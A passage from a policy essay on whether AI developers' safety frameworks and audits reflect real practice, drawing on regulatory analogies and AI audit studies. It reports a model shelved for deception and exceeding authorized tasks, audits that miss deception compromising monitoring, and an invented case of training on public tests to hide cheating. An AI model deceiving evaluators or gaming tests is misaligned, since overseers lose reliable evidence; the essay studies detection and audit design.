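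Whether a developer's voluntary safety policy counts under SB 53 would depend on how a court reads the law. The law defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the voluntary policy also seems to fit that definition. The law also bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, wherever a developer makes them. An attorney general could use either point against a company that broke its voluntary promises and claimed they did not count.

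Anthropic likewise published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The companies have legitimate reasons for this, because a legal document has to use the law's definitions and a voluntary policy can change as the science does. But a company that wanted to limit its liability would do the same, so the separation alone is weak evidence of their motives.

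The legal document also contains a good deal of copied text. OpenAI's definitions of cyberattack risk and weapons risk follow the Code's for long stretches, with only a few words changed. This copying is harmless because companies that face the same risk may as well define it the same way, and a definition doesn't describe what a company does. A departure from SB 53's wording matters more. The law counts incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, while OpenAI refers to more than 50 fatalities. An accident that badly injured 200 people and killed nobody would not meet OpenAI's figure, although it might still fall under its broader category of severe harm.

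### Two responses to the EU's list of risks

Harmful manipulation shows how developers respond when an authority names a new risk. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Three months later, the EU Code listed harmful manipulation as one of four risks, and OpenAI's legal document now has a heading for it.

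Under the heading, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It also says that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but the section does not define a tier. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. The AI Office may have seen some of these tiers, because it receives the full framework while the public gets a summary.

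The admission counts in OpenAI's favor. OpenAI could have written three plausible tiers and let readers assume it tested for them. Its preference for monitoring is also reasonable, because a campaign to sway an election may be easier to spot across thousands of accounts than in laboratory tests. Even so, OpenAI probably included the heading only because the Code lists the risk.

Google DeepMind responded differently. In September 2025, two months after the Code came out, it added harmful manipulation, with a capability threshold, to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. This may be real uptake, because a threshold, unlike a heading, gives staff something to test for. The timing suggests the Code had some influence, but Google may have planned the change already. Better evidence of uptake would be test results that differ from one model to the next, or a model that Google altered because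 of its test results.

### Evidence against the argument

AI developers are easier to scrutinize than most of the companies in the earlier cases. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only 12 developers with published frameworks. One person could read them all in a few days, whereas the SEC receives thousands of annual reports. Journalists noticed when OpenAI dropped a risk from its framework, and the Midas Project compared a release with the clause that was supposed to govern it. This scrutiny works well for catching deleted promises and loose wording, but less well for catching a well-written description of a team that does not exist.

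Some developers also oppose the kind of legal protection that would make an empty match most valuable. In its June 2026 proposal for a federal law, Anthropic (2026) argued that compliance alone should not give companies a safe harbor from liability under state law, and that transparency alone is not sufficient. But a company risks little by making such a proposal while no such law exists.

A decision that costs a developer money is stronger evidence that its standards affect what it does. Reuters described one in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal, which Reuters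 cited, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

A company that only wanted a document that looked right would have had little reason to run those tests, and even less to act on them. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI had a working practice behind at least some of its safety claims, but weaker evidence that the published framework led to the decision. Jain referred to company standards, which may be stricter than the public ones or separate from them, and customers might have rejected a model that deceived them and exceeded its instructions. Showing that the framework mattered would require identifying the clause OpenAI applied and establishing that the company would have released the model without that clause.

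## Writing rules and examples that are harder to imitate

A regulator that suspects firms of writing disclosures just to match its template can inspect their practices or, at much lower cost, rewrite the template. It could publish examples of failure, state an objective instead of a list of requirements, demand facts that only the firm has, or keep part of the test secret. These changes make it harder for firms to match the template without the practices to support it, but they also disadvantage honest firms, most often by making them less certain of what the regulator requires.

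### Condemning conduct instead of protecting it

The legal scholar Susan Morse calls the opposite of a safe harbor a "sure shipwreck", a rule that condemns listed conduct and leaves everything else to a general standard. *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (Morse, 2016) argues that the two give people different incentives. The title of a short notice of the article, *Convergence versus bunching* (2015), sums up the difference.

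Suppose a regulator requires a "reasonable" number of safety inspections a year, and four warehouse operators carry out 4, 8, 12 and 20. The regulator then either protects anyone who does at least 12 or condemns anyone who does fewer than 6. The operators might respond like this (the numbers are invented):

| Operator | Standard alone | Safe harbor at 12 | Sure shipwreck below 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
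| A | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| D | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Average | 11 | 10 | 11.5 |

Operators both above and below the safe harbor move to it. B adds four inspections to be certain of complying, and D drops eight because they no longer add any protection. A stays where it is because eight more inspections would cost more than the penalty it expects. The sure shipwreck changes only A's behavior, and A moves exactly to the line. D has no reason to cut back under this rule because it still has to satisfy the standard. But if all four operators had started at 8 inspections, the safe harbor might have raised them all to 12, and the sure shipwreck would have changed nothing.

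Morse's example of convergence is a rule that lets lobbyists spend up to $10 on food and drink for an official without facing questions. *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (University of Texas School of Law, 2025) explains that lobbyists will tend to spend exactly $10. The article also describes a more serious case, in which the Texas Education Agency told school districts in 2004 that they would not raise an audit flag if no more than 8.5% of their students were in special education. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

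Other things may have contributed to the fall, but few would have brought the share so close to the agency's number. The districts were also responding to a promise about audits, which did not make a higher share illegal. In *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (2025), Morse argues that this sort of harm to people outside a safe harbor is especially likely when an intermediary applies the safe harbor, because intermediaries dislike risk and want to save on monitoring. An insurer could cause the same harm by refusing to cover any operator whose filing departs from the regulator's sample paragraph, even a warehouse that controls its risks well in an unusual way.

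A regulator can also write sure shipwrecks (descriptions of what will definitely fail) for disclosures, but these are harder to evade if they condemn facts rather than wording. If the regulator announces that "we may consider stopping work" is inadequate, firms can write "we will consider stopping work" instead. If it condemns any arrangement in which the safety officer has not opened an incident report for 30 days, a firm has to change what the officer does or lie about it. To enforce this rule, the regulator has to find out what the officer does.

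A rejected example can also show firms the smallest change that would have made it acceptable, as the patent office's paired claims on neural networks did. Accountants seemed to ignore a rejection when they read it beside an approval, so a regulator may do better to publish some rejections without an approval alongside.

### Stating an objective in place of a list

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose standards companies use in much of the world, tried a more ambitious redesign. Investors had complained that the notes to company accounts contained too much irrelevant information and too little that mattered. Feedback to the board suggested that companies, auditors and regulators often treated its disclosure requirements as a checklist. IASB's *Disclosure Initiative* (2023) reports that people blamed this partly on the standards themselves, which listed many mandatory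 items and seldom explained why anyone wanted them.

In March 2021 the board proposed to make the objective mandatory and most of the items optional. Each standard would describe what investors needed to know and how they might use it, and the company would decide what to disclose. The board tested the idea on two existing standards, one on fair value (what an asset would sell for today) and one on employee benefits such as pensions. A company with a pension plan would have had to explain how it expected the plan to affect its future cash flows. It could have left out the detailed analysis of how the figures respond to each assumption, which investors seldom used.

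An objective is harder to imitate than a list because a company can't meet it just by including the right headings. It is also harder to enforce, because an auditor has to argue with the company about what investors need instead of checking for missing figures, which takes minutes. Investors may also be unable to compare companies, since one might show its expected pension payments year by year while another gives a single average, even if both are honestly trying to meet the objective. Privacy notices were similarly hard to compare before US bank regulators introduced a standard form.

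The board received 111 comment letters. Almost everyone liked its plan to consult investors earlier, and many supported specific objectives, but many opposed making the items optional. Respondents suggested a "middle-ground approach", which the board adopted for future standards. Under this approach, a company must meet specific objectives and disclose the listed items, and it may need to add more if the items do not satisfy the objective.

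The board abandoned its changes to the two test standards. Nearly half of the respondents had not commented on them, and the feedback suggested that the changes might cost companies more than they were worth to investors. Several national and regional standard setters had also advised against going ahead, according to the IASB's *Summary of feedback from ASAF on the possible courses of action*.

The pilot therefore shows what people expected objectives to do, but not whether objectives reduce boilerplate. Fifty companies tried out the draft requirements, which was a reasonable way to measure cost, but a company in a trial has little reason to game the rules. Many respondents also doubted that new drafting would solve the problem unless companies, auditors and regulators changed their behavior.

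The compromise is still better than a bare list. A company that fills in every item but leaves investors uninformed has not complied, so the objective works as a mild substance override. The board also explains how investors use the information, which gives an honest preparer some idea of which facts matter most, much as fact-weighting guidance does.

### Asking for facts that only the firm has

California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, came to require less detail as it moved through the legislature. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes. The drafters first asked for "a description" of the data. After companies and their lobbyists objected, the drafters asked for "a high-level summary", and later let developers report the number of data points in general ranges.

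The answers are similarly vague. OpenAI listed "publicly available data", synthetic data, and data from partners, users and staff. Google published one brief statement for services ranging from advertising to YouTube, and said its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic gave more detail than either, but Shen and colleagues judged none of the disclosures specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

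A form could instead ask for numbers, dates, thresholds and names. Safety frameworks often contain sentences like this invented one: "We test our models for dangerous capabilities and apply appropriate safeguards before release." Any developer could file this sentence, regardless of how it tested its models or what safeguards it applied. The table breaks the sentence into fields and gives an invented developer's answers.

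| Field | Answer | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Test used, and version of the model tested | 200 hacking tasks, on the version released to customers | Choose tasks that do not reveal what the model can do |
| Date of the test | March 3, 24 days before release | Give a false date |
| Score that triggers extra safeguards, and date it was set | 40%, set on January 10 | Set the score after an unrecorded trial run |
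| Result | 31% | Give the model poor instructions or tools, so that it scores low |
| Person who can block the release | The head of safety, by name | Grant the power on paper and overrule any attempt to use it |
| Last release that this person delayed | A model in August, by nine days | Relabel a delay that happened for another reason |

The last field is the hardest to fill with standard wording. A developer whose head of safety has never delayed anything has to write "none" or invent an event. A reader can ask about a "none", though it doesn't prove a sham, since every model may have passed. The field would also have distinguished the two warehouse operators, because only one had a safety officer who had ever stopped work.

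Fields like these also reduce the advantage that vague promises have under California's fines. A state lawyer can easily prove that a developer left a date blank, so vagueness is much more likely to bring a penalty once the law requires a date. But the form does not control how demanding the answers are, so a developer could set its trigger at 95% and still fill in every field truthfully.

A required number can be wrong. Shen and colleagues point to food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Firms may also over-report when that is the safer mistake. After a US law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company is less likely to face a penalty for declaring sesame than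 for omitting it. Google's "may include" similarly protects the company if copyrighted material turns up, but gives an author almost no information.

Honest firms also have reasons to dislike such fields. The AI developer xAI sued to block AB 2013, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". That description is strong for a law that accepts general ranges, and would fit better if the law demanded the exact source and size of every dataset. The table's fields reveal less about how to build a model, though a developer could use a published list of hacking tasks to train its model to do badly on them.

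Precise answers can also look more comparable than they are. A score of 31% on one developer's test may indicate a more dangerous model than 60% on another's. The regulator could fix this by requiring all developers to use the same test, but then they would know exactly what to prepare for.

### Keeping part of the test secret

Whether a regulator should announce what it will check depends on how heavily it can punish. Suppose it wants firms to adopt ten safety practices that cost $1 million each, but has enough staff to check only two. A firm loses L for each checked practice it lacks.

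If the regulator announces the two practices, a firm that cares only about money adopts those two as long as L is above $1 million, and ignores the other eight. If the regulator keeps its choice secret and picks at random, each practice has a 20% chance of a check, so the firm adopts a practice only when

20% × L > $1 million, or L > $5 million

At L = $6 million, the firm adopts all ten practices under secrecy. At L = $4 million, it adopts none, and the regulator would have done better to announce the two. Because secrecy spreads the same threat over more practices, a weak threat can fail to make the firm adopt any of them.

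The calculation assumes that firms know how many practices the regulator can check. Almendares and Gilbert (2025), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, argue that vague standards can increase compliance by hiding how much the state can enforce. If a firm hears nothing after breaking a precise rule, it can infer that nobody is checking, but after falling short of a vague standard, it may conclude that the regulator looked and found its conduct acceptable.

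A regulator can publish all ten practices, then draw two by lot to check after firms have filed. Firms then know what they have to do but not which practices will be checked, and the expected penalty is the same as before. This is much fairer than testing firms on practices they have to guess.

The US Federal Reserve's stress tests show why a regulator might find it hard to keep its criteria secret. The Fed introduced the tests after the 2008 financial crisis to estimate how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. The results help set how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. For years the Fed did not publish the full models that produced the estimates.

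A bank that has the Fed's stress test model can run any portfolio through it and see the result, so publishing the model gives the bank an unlimited supply of worked examples. If the model underestimates losses on one kind of loan, a bank can make more of those loans and appear safer without reducing its risk. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reported that critics of publication feared such gamesmanship.

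But a bank that can't see the Fed's stress-test model can't show that it is wrong, even if the error raises the capital the bank must hold. Business groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the secrecy broke the law on how federal agencies make rules, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. Some officials also wanted more openness. Hintze (2026), in *Fed’s Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as ‘Step in the Right Direction’*, reports that Randal Quarles, the Fed's vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021, had argued for it from inside the Fed.

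The banks have largely won. In October 2025, Federal Reserve staff asked the board to approve a proposal to publish the models and the 2026 scenarios for public comment (Federal Reserve, 2025). The board finalized the reforms by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026). The Fed will now invite comments on its scenarios every year and base capital requirements on the average of two years' results.

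The details come from Bao's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Fed will also seek comments on material changes to its models, and the averaging begins in 2028. The Fed expects capital requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, with little change in their overall level. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and so make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the advocacy group Better Markets, thinks the Fed should stop using the tests to set capital requirements and use them flexibly to look for weaknesses. Banks would then have less to gain from preparing for a particular model.

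It is too early to say who was right. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' total capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any year since a 2020 reform. The Fed had published draft scenarios eight months earlier, so banks had time to prepare, but the scenarios may also have been milder or the banks healthier. The result did not affect any bank's capital requirements, because the Fed had decided in February to leave them unchanged until 2027, when it could use models that took account of public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026).

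Under the final rules, a bank with a large trading business will still face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. This makes preparation harder even when banks know the models, because a bank that arranges its trades to survive a fall in share prices may lose more under the other shock. A regulator could also measure each bank's holdings as of a date before it publishes the scenario, so that banks can't rearrange them in time.

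A regulator of AI developers could publish the capabilities it wants tested and the scores that matter, but withhold the questions. Withholding them is especially useful for AI because a model that has seen the questions in training may do well without having the ability they are supposed to measure. Shen and colleagues note that outsiders struggle to detect this kind of contamination. Secrecy is less useful for the written framework, since a developer has to know what the law requires it to describe.

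### When nobody acts on the answers

Better rules and examples may achieve little if nobody uses the disclosures that result. Shen and colleagues describe three fallacies in disclosure policy, each of which overlooks a gap. The specification gap is between a policy's goal and the information it requires. The enforcement gap is between what firms must disclose and what anyone checks. The impact gap is between disclosure and any change in behavior.

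Because of the specification gap, even a precise and truthful answer can leave out what a reader needs to know. A novelist, for example, may want to know whether a developer trained a model on a particular book. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their data include copyrighted material, but a "yes" doesn't tell the novelist whether that book was used. The novelist needs a way to look up the title. Shen and colleagues call this membership access and found no current policy that requires it.

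AB 2013 also makes no agency responsible for enforcing it. California's attorney general can probably sue under a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of some of its transparency rules. A Californian developer that lists copyrighted books honestly may help their authors sue, so it could rationally prefer the small penalty for saying too little.

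The chance that a regulator discovers an empty match is roughly the chance that someone looks multiplied by the chance that they can prove it. A better form improves only the second. With invented numbers:

| | 2% chance that someone looks | 20% chance that someone looks |
|---|---|---|
| Vague form, 10% chance of proof | 0.2% | 2% |
| Precise form, 80% chance of proof | 1.6% | 16% |

The precise form makes discovery eight times as likely in both columns. But if nobody checks, the chance is zero whatever the form requires. The record on food labels is discouraging. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels, and both it and the US Department of Agriculture stopped checking labels by random sampling.

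Competitors, journalists and researchers can do some of the reading that a regulator would. The juice company POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over a drink whose label it said exaggerated the pomegranate content. A form can make this reading easier by putting every firm's answers in the same format and in one place, and Shen and colleagues recommend both. Ordinary customers are less likely to help, because they already receive more disclosures than they can absorb.

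The impact gap may remain even then. If every capable model has learned from much the same copyrighted text, a customer who objects has no alternative to switch to, and developers have little reason to change. The information could still support a lawsuit or a new law. A legislature that has neither in mind should ask what it expects the form to do.

The table compares what each design costs, with the safe harbor as a baseline.

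| Design | Certainty for firms | Comparability for readers | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | High for firms inside it | Good, though matching filings may hide different practices | Can harm people outside it whose conduct is lawful |
| Sure shipwreck | Firms know what fails but not what passes | Little improvement | Can catch an unusual practice that works |
| Objective alone | Low, because firms must judge what readers need | Poor | Favors firms with expensive advisers |
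| Objective with required items | Moderate, since completing the items may not be enough | Good for the items, weaker for anything added | Makes some firms report items that matter little to them |
| Firm-specific fields | High about what to report, lower about which answers are acceptable | Good only if firms use the same tests and units | Can expose trade secrets and burden small firms |
| Secret criteria | Very low | Good if every firm faces the same test | Firms cannot challenge mistakes they cannot see |
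| Published criteria, checked at random | High about duties, none about which the regulator will check | Limited, because firms face different checks | Luck decides which violators get caught |

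## Checking the practice behind the document

A regulator can keep its form unchanged and send inspectors to check whether the answers are true. This discourages empty matches by raising q, the chance of discovery in the inequality qL < s. An inspector who asked to see the second warehouse operator's mailbox would learn in minutes what its filing hid. But inspectors also work from rules and write reports, and firms can learn to satisfy those too.

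### Whose standard the auditor uses

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors verify leading AI developers' claims, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The auditors would also evaluate the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards, including laws, industry best practice and the developers' own policies. Auditors would need confidential information for this work that the developers can't safely publish.

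Auditing a firm against its own claims can give a very different result from auditing it against an outside standard. Suppose two warehouse operators each have 100 incident reports, and the outside standard requires the safety officer to review at least 90% of reports within a week.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in its filing | The officer reviews every report within a day | The officer receives every report |
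| What the officer did | Reviewed 97 within a day | Received 100 and reviewed none |
| Audit against its own claim | Fails | Passes |
| Audit against the outside standard | Passes | Fails |

If A expects only the first kind of audit, its lawyer will advise it to claim less next year. Fines for broken promises encourage vague frameworks for the same reason. Customers may encourage stronger claims, since a buyer comparing two audited firms will prefer the one with the stronger verified claim. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to create this kind of competition. It works only if buyers read the claims as well as the verdict, because B could truthfully say it "passed an independent audit".

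Outside standards avoid this problem, but Brundage and colleagues note that existing AI regulations contain few substantive ones and generally just require a company to have some kind of safety policy. An auditor who applies such a law therefore checks the company mostly against its own policy.

A review by METR, the nonprofit that wrote the example safety framework, shows the value of checking a company's claims. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had become too capable for most tests of this to be informative, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff instead. METR also drew on its own measurements of Claude models,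 so it did not have to take the survey at face value.

METR published a review and then an updated version, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the update (METR, 2026). A review can thus make a document more accurate, but improving the practice behind it takes more. A company can disclose that its evidence is a small survey without collecting better evidence.

### What a cheap audit misses

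Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. They warn that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors use | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of one system, and company statements taken largely at face value | Gaps between documents and actual practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats of some internal tests, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
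| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

A level 1 audit is therefore poorly suited to catching an empty match. At level 2, auditors can read the release checklist, ask the people who signed it what they did, and rerun a test to see whether the company reported it fairly. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They wrote in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible. Some of the co-authors work at organizations that assess AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research,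 so they have an interest in more auditing. Their list of what cheap audits miss is more persuasive because it exposes weaknesses in the audits they could most easily sell.

Even a careful audit can mislead if its scope is narrow. A developer usually has many models, including internal ones with wider permissions or fewer safeguards than the public product. If it offers only its safest product for inspection, the auditor may write an accurate and favorable report that leaves out the greatest danger. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry as they learn more, and to treat an unjustified refusal of access as a bad sign.

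### Audits that meet the standard and miss the point

Auditors' reports can follow a template as closely as the filings they are supposed to check. US crime laboratories use software to interpret DNA samples, including mixtures from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the sample supports the theory that a suspect contributed to it. Each laboratory has to test the software before using it in criminal cases, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out what those tests should cover.

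In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) treat the tests as audits. They checked five reports from four laboratories, all on a program called STRmix, against the standard and found that all five could count as compliant. Yet none of the reports set limits on which kinds of sample the software should be used for, even though the main purpose of testing is to establish which kinds it handles reliably, so that laboratories don't use it on the others.

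The reports did not call any result a failure. The Maryland State Police found that the software missed true contributors at rates of up to 16% and concluded that it had performed "as expected", but their report did not define an acceptable rate. A report from New York City's medical examiner described false matches as "not a failure of STRmix".

The standard's wording allows laboratories to test the software in different ways. An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample, and in one New York test the analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Two other laboratories gave the software the correct number, which an analyst in a real case would not know. The standard allows both methods because laboratories only have to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate. It also requires "sufficient" studies but doesn't define the word. One laboratory used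 eight samples to check whether repeated runs gave consistent results, and another used one.

These findings are better evidence of how little the standard requires than of how laboratories responded to it. Three of the reports predate the standard, so nobody could have written them to match it, and only Maryland's claims compliance. Jin and colleagues also chose the most permissive reading whenever the wording was ambiguous, so a strict accreditor might reject some of the reports. They could study only five of the roughly 100 reports they estimate exist.

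The reports resemble each other in language and structure, which is some evidence of copying from another source. Jin and colleagues attribute the resemblance partly to a reporting template from STRmix's developers. Two of the reports carry a developer's copyright, which suggests that the developers may also have done some of the testing.

A laboratory that sets a precise limit risks having its evidence excluded. In two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, courts excluded STRmix-type evidence because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory's own tests had established. In another, *Anderson*, the court treated compliance with published standards as a reason to admit the evidence. A laboratory that reports no limit can still claim compliance, and the defense has less to cite against it.

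New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of some hiring software, leaves room for evasion before an audit starts. Wright and colleagues, cited by Jin and colleagues, found that companies have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or decided that it did not apply, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Lam and colleagues, who carried out audits under the law, concluded that an audit standard should consist of "verifiable or observable conditions".

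Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard name who must do each task, set a minimum amount of work and require the intermediate steps. A DNA laboratory would have to write down the range of samples it intends to analyze. Anyone could then compare that range with the samples the laboratory tested, which is impossible if the laboratory reports only that the software is fit for use.

### Whether to announce inspections

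A firm that knows when the auditor is coming can behave well just for that day. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a firm that reports a rate in each of 12 rounds to an auditor who checks some of the rounds. The rate could be the share of incident reports that a warehouse's safety officer reviewed. In the simulation, a dishonest firm adds five percentage points to the true rate.

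When the firm knew which four of the twelve rounds the auditor would check, it told the truth in those four and overstated the rate in the other eight, and the auditor never caught it. When the auditor picked the four rounds at random and kept them secret, it caught a firm that overstated the rate in every round after 1.3 rounds on average. A firm that guessed which rounds would be checked and reported honestly in those lasted only a little longer, 2.1 rounds.

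Private dates do not stop a firm from hiding behind a small sample. The auditor in the simulation ignores any gap that chance could plausibly explain, up to a margin of

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the reported rate and n is the number of cases behind it. At a rate of 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 9.8 points for 100. The firm can therefore hide a five-point exaggeration by reporting on fewer cases, even if the auditor checks every round. A rule that flagged any sample below 500 caught this at the first check. It would also flag an honest warehouse that had few incidents.

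The firms in Burnat and Davidson's simulation follow fixed scripts and face no fines, and the auditor always learns the true rate in the rounds it checks. The simulation can show which tricks would work under a given inspection schedule, but not how many real firms would use them.

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that announced inspection is more cost-effective. They model a company that has to remove the influence of a person's data from a trained AI model, a process called machine unlearning. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, so the company is tempted to do it badly. Let ε measure how incomplete the removal is, with zero meaning complete, and let m be the number of tests the auditor runs. In the main version of the model, the chance of detection is

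1 − e^(−mε)

If ε is 1, one test catches the company 63% of the time and two catch it 86% of the time. A company that fails pays a fine and has to redo the removal.

If the auditor keeps the number of tests, m, secret, its choice can't influence the company, so it picks the m that brings in the most fine revenue after costs. If it announces m first, it can take the company's reaction into account. Lin and colleagues prove that the auditor's total payoff is always higher when it announces m.

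That payoff counts fine revenue, savings on inspections and better compliance as benefits. An auditor that cares enough about money will announce fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company will remove less data. A regulator whose job is to protect privacy should not consider this an improvement. If the auditor gives enough weight to compliance, it announces at least as many tests as it would have run in secret, and the company complies at least as well. The model also assumes that the tests are independent, but in practice several tests of the same AI model may share a weakness.

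The two studies are compatible because Lin and colleagues' auditor announces how much it will inspect, while Burnat and Davidson's keeps the inspection dates secret. A regulator could promise four inspections a year and choose the dates at random. Auditing AI developers at fixed intervals has a further drawback, because a company may change its product the week after an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, adding a review after each major release or incident, and automatically monitoring the parts that change most.

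### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the role of such evaluators was to verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. The first task is to audit the company against its own claims, and the others go beyond that.

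Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and tell readers which findings depended on redacted evidence, so readers know where they have to trust METR's judgment.

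The same assessment shows why outside access to a company's private documents matters. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic described a large speedup from AI in its public August report, but said it had not reached a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Because the public statement was consistent with the estimate, nobody could have found fault with it without seeing the private version.

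SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

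Money is less of a concern, since METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work. But companies provide the access, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may fear losing it if its findings are unfavorable. Gyges's most serious objection is therefore that companies can revoke access. Even so, "no" seems too strong, because in November METR publicly corrected the impression left by Anthropic's own report and disclosed the redactions.

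OpenAI had more control over a report that METR published in June 2026. METR (2026) disclosed that it tested the company's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. A company with that power can hold up the whole report as well as remove parts of it.

| | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
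|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad role that Anthropic's chief executive outlined | METR's own software tasks, plus OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with internal tools | The final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning |
| Control over publication | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | OpenAI had to approve the post |

OpenAI has described its outside testing as open-ended, with each team applying its own methods. That freedom helps teams test a model, but an assessor who wants to know whether managers overruled a safety team also needs permission to question the people involved.

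All of these arrangements are voluntary. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains, and developers won't be able to withdraw because they dislike a report. But if auditors mainly check whether developers follow their own frameworks, the requirement will give developers another reason to promise little. Developers may also look for lenient auditors if they can choose who audits them. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms and an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that has overseen US financial auditors since the Enron scandal.

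### Tests that need no company document

Outsiders can measure some things just by using the product. For example, METR evaluated models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families in 2025 without the companies' involvement. A developer can't improve its result on such a test by rewriting its safety framework.

The result still depends on the tester's choices. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on its software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Two honest testers could therefore rank the same models differently.

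A developer could also train a model on a published test. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a test measures how often models cheat on tasks, and that one model cheats in half of all runs. If training on the test's public scenarios cut cheating to 1% on those scenarios but only to 45% on new ones, the model would get an excellent public score while behaving nearly as badly as before. If cheating fell to 2% on new scenarios too, the training would have improved the model's behavior, much as a firm improves if it reads the regulator's example and appoints a real safety officer. A tester can distinguish these cases by keeping some scenarios private and comparing the model's scores on the public and private ones.

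Private scenarios may not stay private, because the tester usually has to send them to the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting "canary" data, which can later show whether a model has trained on the test.

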